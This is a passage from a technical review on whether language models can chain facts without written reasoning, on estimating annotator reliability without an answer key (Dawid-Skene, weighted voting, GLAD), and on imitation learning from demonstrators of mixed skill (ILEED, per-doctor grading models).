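A model could fit the two-step statements by memorizing them, which would be useless on new questions. Abreu and colleagues argue that a bias toward simple solutions can push it toward combining instead. Let $|D|$ be the number of distinct two-step statements in training and $|F|$ the number of single facts. Memorizing takes a table with $|D|$ entries. Looking up two single facts in turn takes a table with $|F|$ entries, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the machinery that chains the look-ups. A learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data will therefore combine facts when

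$$|D| > |F| + \kappa.$$

Each two-step statement must combine facts that a single expert knows, so the experts' fields have to be well connected. For example, an entity with three known facts leading to it and four leading away yields twelve two-step statements from seven facts.

The experiment had 80,000 two-step statements and about 54,500 single facts, so the inequality holds unless the fixed term is very large. A model that had learned the simpler rule would have answered nearly every question correctly, but this one answered only 34% correctly. The argument explains why more examples help, but they help much less than it predicts.

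One likely reason is that it lets both steps use a single table. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a series of different layers. If early layers find the screenwriter, later layers have to find the award. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that those later layers need their own copy of each fact.

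### How reliably models join facts from separate documents

Most controlled tests find that models are bad at combining facts when they must answer without written reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as whom Russ married and where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts and could combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, their answers to new two-step questions were no better than chance, despite training on hundreds of worked examples about other people.

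The same study found that Llama 3 8B could still combine the facts when both appeared in the same training document. It also reached about 20% accuracy when only one fact was invented and it had learned the other in its original training. For example, the invented fact could be a fictional person's favorite programming language, and the real fact could be who created that language.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models got 97% of single facts right and about 1% of two-step questions. Adding two-step statements about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to up to 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine formats the researchers tried. Without the added statements, a model six times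 larger did no better.

Exposure during training matters most for the second step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model could start from a fact it had only seen alone, as long as the second fact had already served as a second step in training. The model failed when it had only seen the second fact alone. For single facts, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers pass it on, so training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve anything.

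This probably explains why Abreu and colleagues got 34% where others got almost nothing. Their test kept *pairs* of facts apart, but the award fact could already have appeared as the second half of some other statement within its own cluster. If real text works the same way, someone must know each half, and someone must also have used the second half in an argument of this form. Such use is least likely where the two fields have had no contact.

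Changing the network helps, but not reliably. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got good results on every type of question by running the input through the same layers twice, so that both steps could use the same stored facts. Zhang and Chen tried a similar network with fewer two-step examples per fact, and it correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions whose linking entity had never played that role in training. They then built networks that feed the linking entity into the second pass as if it were a word in the input. Under ordinary next-word training, the best version peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

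Large commercial models do better on facts from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions that combined facts unlikely to appear together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60%. Gemini's score fell to 34% with three steps, and every model was at or near chance with four. There is a small possibility that Gemini used hidden reasoning on some questions, which would inflate its scores.

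The drop with each added step fits an experiment in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), in which the number of training questions a small model needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. Greenblatt's results show that the ability has improved, but we can't tell from them how much imitation contributed, because developers also train such models by other methods.

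Writing out the reasoning avoids most of the difficulty. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, finding the award is a single-fact question that some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns combination back into selection. The model then has to identify which facts to recall and recall them correctly.

In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested this with real Wikipedia articles. They trained three models on the articles, then trained them to write out the relevant ones from memory before answering questions. When each article was a separate training example, the models answered 57% to 70% of the questions correctly. Placing related articles side by side in training raised the score of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 57% to as much as 69% on one set of questions and from 62% to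 79% on the other. The gain depended on letting the model use earlier articles as context for later ones during training, so it came partly from someone's prior judgment that the articles belonged together.

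## Estimating each person's reliability without an answer key

Voting and specialization both work on pooled data that doesn't record who gave which answer. If the data does identify each person, a learner can estimate how reliable each one is and give more weight to the more reliable ones. It can do this without an answer key, as long as the people have answered many of the same questions.

### A hidden answer and a table of errors for each person

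The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which estimates how often clinicians make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In their example, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One rated every form three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyzes these ratings.

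Dawid and Skene treat the correct rating as a latent truth, an unobserved variable for which the ratings are evidence. Let $\pi(t)$ be the share of questions whose true answer is $t$. Each person $i$ has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $\theta_i(a|t)$ that this person answers $a$ when the truth is $t$. The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one person's error carries no information about another's. If $a_{iq}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $q$, and there are $M$ people, the probability of all their answers to that question is

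$$P(a_{1q},\dots,a_{Mq}) \;=\; \sum_t \pi(t)\prod_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i(a_{iq}|t).$$

A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure because it lets us weight each of a person's possible answers separately. Suppose a cautious radiologist reports 95% of real fractures, but also reports a fracture in 20% of healthy patients. When she reports a fracture, the odds that there is one rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. When she reports none, the odds that the bone is intact rise by a factor of 0.80/0.05, or 16.

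At the start, nobody knows the true answers or the confusion matrices, but either would yield the other. Given the matrices, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the true answer to question $q$ is $t$:

$$P_q(t) \;=\; \frac{\pi(t)\prod_i \theta_i(a_{iq}|t)}{\sum_{t'}\pi(t')\prod_i \theta_i(a_{iq}|t')}.$$

Given those probabilities, the matrices follow by counting. Each question counts partly toward each of its possible answers:

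$$\theta_i(a|t) \;=\; \frac{\sum_{q:\,a_{iq}=a} P_q(t)}{\sum_{q} P_q(t)}, \qquad \pi(t) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} P_q(t).$$

The sums for $\theta_i$ cover the questions that person $i$ answered, and $N$ is the total number of questions. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), usually starts from the share of votes for each answer, then alternates between the two steps until the estimates stabilize. No round makes the observed answers less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure". However, the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that EM can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting point matters.

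### Why agreement reveals reliability

The loop grades people against answers it inferred from those same people. This can work, despite seeming circular, because reliable people agree with one another more often than unreliable people do.

Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is true. Persons $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

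$$A_{ij} \;=\; p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Let $c_{ij}$ be twice the agreement rate minus one. Multiplying out gives

$$c_{ij} \;=\; 2A_{ij}-1 \;=\; (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three people have three agreement rates and three unknown reliabilities. Suppose persons 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, persons 1 and 3 on 66%, and persons 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only person 1:

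$$(2p_1-1)^2 \;=\; \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} \;=\; \frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24} \;=\; 0.64.$$

So $2p_1-1$ is 0.8, and person 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for person 2 and 70% for person 3, without using an answer key.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Towards Group Learning* (2022), which also uses the weights derived below, models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with a 90% reliable expert on 66% of questions and with a 60% reliable expert on 54%, so a 30-point gap in reliability becomes a 12-point gap in agreement.

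The calculation needs at least three people, because two people give only one equation for two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74%, for example, fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, and also fits two accuracies of about 85%. A third person who guesses at random doesn't help, because every $c$ involving that person is zero. Outside information can substitute for a third person. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to only two language models and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

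The three people must also make independent errors, since the equations attribute any extra agreement to skill. Even then, two solutions fit the same data. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, with every answer flipped. Knowing that one particular person is right more than half the time is enough to choose between them. Starting the loop from a majority vote makes a similar assumption about the group.

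Estimating reliability this way also requires that a true answer exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises against labeling text with language models where disagreement among experts is meaningful and not just noise. The same caution applies here, because a person who uses a different definition from everyone else will look unreliable.

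With more than two possible answers and unrestricted confusion matrices, agreement between pairs of people is not generally enough. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain that three people's joint answers are enough if their confusion matrices are invertible, which roughly means that no true answer produces a pattern of responses that a mix of the others could reproduce. The solution is again unique only up to relabeling the answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that pairs are enough if, for each answer, there is someone who almost never gives it wrongly. Pairs are also easier to measure in practice, since the known data requirement for the same precision is larger for triples by a factor of roughly the number of possible answers.

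The loop recovers the same figures as the equations, but slowly. For the three people above, scoring each against the majority vote gives 89%, 85% and 77%. This overestimates the two weaker people, partly because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. With unlimited questions, one round of the loop changes the estimates to 88%, 82% and 72%, and two more change them to 88%, 81% and 71%. Further rounds move them toward 90%, 80% and 70%.

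### How much each vote should count

Once the reliabilities are available, the best way to combine votes follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose answers A and B are equally common and errors are independent and symmetric. After the votes, the odds that A is correct are

$$\frac{P(A\,|\,\text{votes})}{P(B\,|\,\text{votes})} \;=\; \prod_{i\text{ says }A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\Bigg/\prod_{i\text{ says }B}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

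Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote counts with the log-odds weight

$$w_i \;=\; \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. A person who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one who is right 90% of the time has 2.20, and one who is right 99% of the time has 4.60. A coin-tosser has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

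Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the log-odds weighting rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and give a short proof that no other rule does better. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a similar proof. If person 1 votes one way and persons 2 and 3 vote the other way, then either person 1 is right and the others are wrong, or the reverse. Any rule must pick a side, so it can be right in only one of those two cases. Log-odds weighting always picks the side that is right in the more probable case. The best rule's accuracy is therefore the sum of the larger probabilities from all such pairs of cases.

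For the panel with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, all three are right with probability 0.504 and all wrong with probability 0.006. When person 1 stands alone, person 1 is right with probability 0.054 and the other two with probability 0.056. When person 2 stands alone the figures are 0.024 and 0.126, and for person 3 they are 0.014 and 0.216. The larger ones add up to

$$0.504+0.056+0.126+0.216 \;=\; 0.902.$$

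### When the weighted vote beats the best person

The panel's 90.2% is better than its best member's 90%, but only just. The weighted vote can differ from the best person's answer only if the others can outvote that person. They are most likely to do so when they all disagree with the best person at once. If their combined weight is still smaller, the best person always wins, and the vote merely repeats that person's answers. If it is larger, the vote sometimes overrules the best person, and when it does it is right more often than wrong. For people who do better than chance, the weighted vote therefore beats the best person exactly when

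$$w_{\text{best}} \;<\; \sum_{i\neq\text{best}} w_i.$$

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition is sufficient. It is easy to check by multiplying odds. In the first panel, the others' odds of 4 and 2.33 multiply to 9.33, slightly more than the best person's 9.

| Accuracies | Plain imitator | Plain vote | Best weighting | Gain over the best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
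| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0.2 points |
| 80%, 75%, 70% | 75% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 70% | 79.2% | 90% | None |

The panel without a standout member gains the most. In the last panel, the two weaker people have odds of 1.5 each, or 2.25 together, far below the best member's 9. Weighting therefore can't make that panel more accurate than its best member, but it avoids the 11-point loss from a plain vote. A learner trained on the weighted answers would match the best demonstrator, while one that copied the raw answers would be right 70% of the time.

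With three people, the weights only determine whether to take a vote or follow one person. An error in the estimates matters little when the two options perform about equally well. In the first panel, following the best person instead of taking a vote would lose only 0.2 points, but in the last panel, wrongly taking a vote would lose 10.8.

A panel with enough weak voters will pass the test, but the gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile. It takes six people who are right 60% of the time to outweigh one who is right 90% of the time. The six overrule the expert only when they all agree, so the panel's accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.1%.

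Large panels can do much better. Berend and Kontorovich define a panel's potential as

$$\Phi \;=\; \sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right) w_i,$$

and prove that the best rule's error is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. They also prove a lower bound, which shows that the error cannot be small unless $\Phi$ is large. For 100 people who are each right 60% of the time, the upper bound is 13%, while the actual error is about 2%. This assumes that all 100 make independent errors.

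More possible answers also make the best person easier to beat. With $K$ options and wrong answers spread evenly, Ai and colleagues show that the best weight is

$$w_i \;=\; \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

When there are many options, two people who err independently will rarely choose the same wrong one, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. With six options, even the panel of 90%, 60% and 60% passes the test. Ai and colleagues simulated four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The best weighting scored 91.4% with two options, 94.9% with four and 96.8% with ten, while the best voter stayed at about 90%.

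### Questions that differ in difficulty

The Dawid-Skene model gives a person the same error rates on every question. In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model called GLAD (generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties) that relaxes this. Each person has an ability $\alpha_i$, each question has an ease $\beta_q$ that is always positive, and the probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ is right on question } q) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_q}}.$$

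A person with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on questions with an ease of 1 and 55% of the time on questions with an ease of 0.1. Each person's ability and each question's ease are again unknown, and a version of the same loop estimates them.

In GLAD, the log-odds of being right are $\alpha_i\beta_q$, so the ease of a question multiplies everybody's weight on it by the same amount. If a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, its ease never changes which one wins. Ease does affect the estimates of ability, since someone who was given hard questions no longer looks less able than someone who was given easy ones. It also shows which answers to trust less. But because ease is always positive, able people come close to guessing on a hard question, and the model cannot represent a question that most of them get wrong.

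### How much data it takes

A few dozen questions are often too few to estimate accuracy this way. Persons 2 and 3 in the example agree 62% of the time in the long run, but over 50 shared questions the observed rate will typically be off by about 7 points. If it is 7 points too low and the other two agreement rates are exact, the formula gives person 1 an impossible accuracy of more than 110%. Over 5,000 questions the typical error is 0.7 points, and an underestimate of that size gives 91%.

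The full Dawid-Skene model needs more data because it estimates $K(K-1)$ probabilities for each person, which is 20 on a five-point scale. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, note that it often overfits small datasets and describe two simpler versions. One gives each person a separate accuracy for each true answer, and the other a single accuracy. They also propose a simple method that alternates between taking a weighted vote and updating the weights. In their experiments, it did at least as well as the leading methods and ran about a hundred times faster.

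Small samples also produce extreme estimates. If a person has never called a healthy patient sick, the counting step sets the probability of that error to zero, and a single "sick" rating from that person outweighs everyone else's ratings. Pullin and colleagues point out that the loop often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results. Their software avoids this by starting each person with roughly the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings for each true answer, 60% of them correct.

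Reliability is hard to estimate even with a partial answer key. Berend and Kontorovich study the case where each person has already answered some questions with known answers. In their analysis, the accuracy of a person's weight depends on how many wrong answers they have given as well as how many right ones. Someone who is right 99% of the time must answer about ten times as many questions as someone who is right 90% of the time for their weight to be estimated as accurately. For very small samples, they analyze a more cautious weight, $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of answers the person got right. This weight never becomes infinite, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

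Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calculates when weighting people by their estimated reliability becomes more accurate than taking a plain average. Weighting loses some accuracy to estimation error, which shrinks as the number of items grows, while a plain average loses a fixed amount by ignoring differences between people. In a simplified model, the number of items at which the two methods are equally accurate is inversely proportional to the square of the variation in reliability. If people differ half as much, weighting needs four times as many items to match the plain average.

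Ahn combined language models' ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations, using 100 random panels of five models, and compared the results with human ratings. With 50 items, the Dawid-Skene ratings correlated less closely with the human ratings than a plain average did on all three tasks (0.514 against 0.518, 0.702 against 0.715, and 0.420 against 0.441), but with the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items, they correlated more closely on all three. Ahn's own method, which needs fewer parameters because it uses the order of the rating scale, beat both at either size. Dropping the model that agreed least with the others did nearly as well as Ahn's method, and slightly better on the small sets of translations.

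### Results against a plain vote and against the best person

On crowdsourced data, the Dawid-Skene model often improves on a plain vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues report the share of wrong answers on three sets of questions with two possible answers.

| Task | Questions | Workers | Plain vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a document relevant to a search? | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
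| Which of two blue birds is in the photo? | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Other ways of estimating reliability can be much worse than voting. One method assumes each worker has a single accuracy and infers the answers from the overall pattern of agreement. It got 49% of the sentence questions wrong, about the same as tossing a coin. The method requires every worker to answer every question, which rarely happens on crowdsourcing sites.

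*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated annotators to test why the Dawid-Skene model outperforms a plain vote. The model's lead was six to seven points when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed real cases more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid-Skene can represent this asymmetry because it estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator instead of a single weight. A simpler scheme, which weighted annotators by their agreement with the consensus, did no better than a plain vote when each item had only three votes, so that each vote made up a third of the consensus it was scored against.

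Researchers who label text with language models disagree about whether estimating each model's reliability is worth the added complexity. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combined eleven models by plain vote, citing earlier studies in which voting beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD for groups of 10 to 20 good annotators. That fits the theory, because equally reliable annotators get equal weights, which makes a plain vote the best rule. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) combined six models in eight ways and reported the average accuracy instead of choosing one method.

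Beating a plain vote is also easier than beating the best person. A survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues includes a biomedical text-labeling task with 120 annotators. On that task, the Dawid-Skene model raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from a plain vote's 0.60 to 0.66. The best single annotator scored 0.84. That score covers only part of the data, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

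Ai and colleagues compared weighted votes with the best of four language models. They estimated each model's accuracy without an answer key by finding the accuracies that best reproduced how often each pair of models gave the same answer.

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions with four options | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
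| Predicting who will drop out of a phone health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the best model on two tasks, by about half a point each time, but lost to it on the exam questions, where the panel should have passed the test easily. The best two models were right 91% and 89% of the time, so with four options, one more model that was right just 30% of the time would have been enough to pass. The models' errors were evidently far from independent.

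## Learning a policy and its demonstrators' expertise together

The Dawid-Skene model compares people who answered the same questions. Records of behavior, such as chess games or the movements of a robot under human control, rarely allow this. Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, which leaves too little overlap to measure agreement. Each action also affects which situations a person faces next, so a weak player spends much of the game in bad positions that a strong player would have avoided. And several actions may be equally good, so two drivers can disagree about which side of an obstacle to pass on without either making a mistake.

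Training one network on every demonstrator's actions makes up for the lack of shared situations, because the network pools data from similar situations. The network can then be a provisional standard for judging each demonstrator, and those who do well by that standard can have more influence on its training.

### One policy and a skill vector for each person

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call their version of this idea ILEED. Its data show who took which action in which situation, but include no rewards or ratings. The model gives each situation $s$ a list of numbers $f(s)$, which stands for how much each of several skills matters there. It gives each demonstrator $i$ a list $\omega_i$ of the same length, which stands for how good that person is at each skill. Nobody names the skills. Training finds whatever numbers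 fit the data. The expertise of person $i$ in situation $s$ is

$$e_i(s) \;=\; \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The inner product $f(s)\cdot\omega_i$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model then treats each person as a blend of the optimal policy $\pi$, which is the same for everyone, and random action:

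$$\pi_i(a|s) \;=\; e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s) + \frac{1-e_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, lower expertise widens the spread around the optimal movements instead.

Training adjusts the policy and both sets of numbers together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This automatically gives able people more influence. If person $i$ takes action $a$, the probability that it came from the policy and not from the random part is

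$$\frac{e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)}{e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)+(1-e_i(s))/|\mathcal{A}|},$$

and training pulls the policy toward the action in proportion to this probability. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and the policy currently gives this one a probability of 50%. If the person's expertise is 0.9, the action came from the policy with probability 98%. If it is 0.1, the figure is 36%.

Beliaev and colleagues work through an example with two skills, two people and three possible actions. The table gives the percentage of the time that each policy chooses each action.

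| Skills needed | Optimal policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Plain imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 20, 20 |
| Both | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Second | 10, 10, 80 | 30, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 80 | 20, 20, 60 |

Plain imitation learns the average of the two demonstrators' policies. ILEED can recover the optimal policy, because a model with one optimal policy and two demonstrators with different weaknesses fits the data better than a model with a single average demonstrator.

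Even so, the plain imitator's most likely action is the right one in every row, because adding equal noise to every action doesn't change their order. With unlimited data, low-temperature sampling would therefore find the optimal policy's most likely action without any record of which demonstrator took which action. Under ILEED's assumptions, estimates of expertise can help only when data are limited or when the learner needs the right action probabilities, not just the most likely action.

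### Whether the true policy is the only good fit

Beliaev and colleagues prove that no policy fits unlimited data better than the true one. The proof assumes that people are such blends, that the network can represent the true policy, and that everyone sometimes visits every situation. But other policies may fit equally well. In the first row of the table, suppose the optimal policy always takes the first action, and the two people have expertise of 0.7 and 0.1. Person 1 then takes the first action with probability $0.7+0.3/3=0.8$ and person 2 with probability $0.1+0.9/3=0.4$, as before. The data from this row can't distinguish someone who perfectly follows a policy that varies its action from someone who imperfectly follows one that always takes the same action.

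Skills shared by several situations can resolve this ambiguity. If every situation needed its own skill, the model could change everyone's expertise in one situation without affecting the others. In the example, the second row needs both skills, so people's expertise there depends on their expertise in the other two rows. Changing it in the first row may therefore worsen the model's fit in the second.

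Their Lemma 3.4 states the condition. Suppose the skill list for situation $s_0$ is a combination of the lists for other situations, $f(s_0)=\sum_k \alpha_k f(s_k)$. A rival policy that fits equally well must divide everyone's expertise in situation $s_k$ by the same constant $C_k$, so it must satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right) \;=\; \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right)\quad\text{for every person } i,$$

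where $\sigma^{-1}(p)=\log(p/(1-p))$. If every situation has such a combination, and no constants with $C_0\neq 1$ solve these equations, the true policy is the only best fit. Each additional person adds an equation, which makes a rival less likely.

The lemma assumes that each situation's skill list is known, but ILEED has to learn these lists. When actions come from a fixed list, though, the rival policies do little harm, because they differ from the true policy only in how random they are and so have the same most likely actions.

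### What the experiments compare

The clearest comparison with the best demonstrator used three small simulated worlds in a row, where the agent had to unlock a door, pass through a gap in a strip of lava and cross an empty room. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert in one world and, in the other two, acted well with probability $\beta$ and at random otherwise.

| $\beta$ | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
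|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED clearly beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators were nearly useless outside their own fields, but did worse than the best demonstrator once they were half competent there. Even with three perfect demonstrators, it fell 0.05 short of them, so imitation itself loses some performance. When the demonstrators are good at everything, combining their skills gains too little to make up for that loss.

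At $\beta=0.01$, plain imitation and ILEED without the demonstrators' identities both scored 0.10. ILEED with a single expertise value for each person scored 0.19, so it needed both the identities and the skills. Its advantage was again averaged over several fields. The learned policy usually failed at the door, although one demonstrator was an expert there.

Beliaev and colleagues also counted how often ILEED, trained on 1,000 recorded actions, beat the best of ten demonstrators with different amounts of noise. They fitted the model 20 times and kept the best fit to the data. Over 100 trials, it beat the best demonstrator every time in the empty room, 95% of the time in the lava world, 29% of the time in a world with obstacles and never in the door task. A little noise helped in the door task, where the program that generated the demonstrations gets stuck in some positions. The program scored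 0.87 on its own and 0.90 when 10% of its actions were random.

ILEED can outperform plain imitation even when its demonstrators are equally skilled, so not all of its advantage comes from telling them apart. In one test in the world with obstacles, all ten demonstrators followed the expert policy 99% of the time, and ILEED scored 0.94 to plain imitation's 0.63. The random part of the model may have let the policy ignore stray actions, as a low temperature also does.

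The human data were recordings of six people who remotely controlled a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. The dataset labels two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Across seven combinations of these groups, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest competing imitation method. These results don't show whether either method beat the best human operator.

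The results also give reason to doubt that ILEED gained by separating good operators from bad ones. It gained 6.7 to 8.0 points when it trained on a single group, whose two operators had the same label, but only 3.3 to 4.0 points with two groups. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. The larger combinations also contained more data, which may explain why the gains shrank, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

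Later work suggests that discarding the weaker operators' demonstrations has little benefit. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) estimates that 62 demonstrations from the "worse" operators are about as useful as 40 from the "better" ones on the same task. *CuraEval* (2026) tested several ways of selecting demonstrations from such mixed-skill data, and none was significantly better than training on everything. An apparent benefit reversed when the evaluation procedure changed.

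Beliaev and colleagues also used ILEED to estimate skill in chess endgames with only kings and pawns. They sorted players rated between 1000 and 2000 into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. From weakest to strongest, the estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is right, though the top two groups are practically tied. The estimates measure how closely each group's play fits a policy that the groups share, including any mistakes that all of them make, so a value of 0.92 doesn't mean that the weakest group finds the best move 92% of the time. The learned policy played poorly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move by Stockfish's estimate, compared with 4.0 for plain imitation.

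### A separate model of each doctor

ILEED assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same policy. Guan and colleagues drop that assumption in the main experiment of their 2017 paper and let a network learn each person's opinions separately. Their data were retinal photographs that doctors graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

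The network has 31 outputs. Thirty each represent one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last represents all the other doctors. The outputs share the layers that process the image, but each output is trained only on images graded by the doctors it represents. For a new image, the network averages the predictions from all 31 outputs.

A second stage keeps these predictions fixed and learns a weight $w_i$ for each doctor. If $I$ is the set of doctors who graded an image, and $p_i$ is the predicted opinion of doctor $i$, training adjusts the weights so that

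$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin I} w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i\notin I} w_i}$$

comes close to the average grade from the doctors in $I$. A doctor's weight therefore depends on how much their predicted opinion helps the others to match what their colleagues said.

Because the network learns the weights together, a doctor with unusual errors can get more weight than equally accurate doctors. Suppose the modeled doctors A and B both give the right grade a probability of 90% on one half of the images and 30% on the other half, while C does the reverse. Averaging A with B leaves these probabilities unchanged, but averaging A with C gives the right grade 60% on every image, which has a lower training penalty than 90% on one half and 30% on the other. The best weights give C one half and split the other half between A and B. The log-odds rule would weight all three equally because it uses only their accuracy, which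 is the same.

| Method | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| Learn the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| The same, with labels corrected for estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| Learn 31 opinions, average them equally | 21.86% |
| The same, with an added model of label noise | 22.76% |
| Learn 31 opinions and one weight for each | 20.58% |
| Weights that depend on the image | 20.63% |
| Weights that depend on the image, with fewer parameters | 20.83% |

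Modeling the doctors separately accounted for 1.97 of the 3.25 points of improvement. Learning how much weight to give each doctor added the other 1.28. Correcting the labels beforehand, with a method related to Dawid-Skene, gained only 0.09 points. Letting the weights vary by image didn't help, perhaps because these doctors were too similar. Guan and colleagues expect weighting to help more when doctors' abilities vary more.

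The reference standard is better than usual. Three retina specialists graded the test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, and the researchers removed those specialists' grades from the training data. But the study compares the networks only with each other, so it doesn't establish that any of them beats the best doctor. The weights are also higher for doctors who agree with their colleagues, so they can't correct an error that most of the doctors share.

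### When a poor demonstrator is consistent

People's mistakes can be consistent rather than random. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), which selects robot data using success and failure labels, gives the example of operators who consistently pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, an unreliable grip. Maia's success at predicting exact blunders suggests that bad habits are common in chess too.

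A habit like this can make ILEED do worse than plain imitation. Suppose there are four ways to grip the spoon. One operator always takes the handle, and two always take the edge. The model can explain one attempt by each operator in three ways:

| Explanation | Probability of the three actions |
|---|---|
| The edge is best, and the first operator acts at random | $1\times1\times\tfrac14 = 0.25$ |
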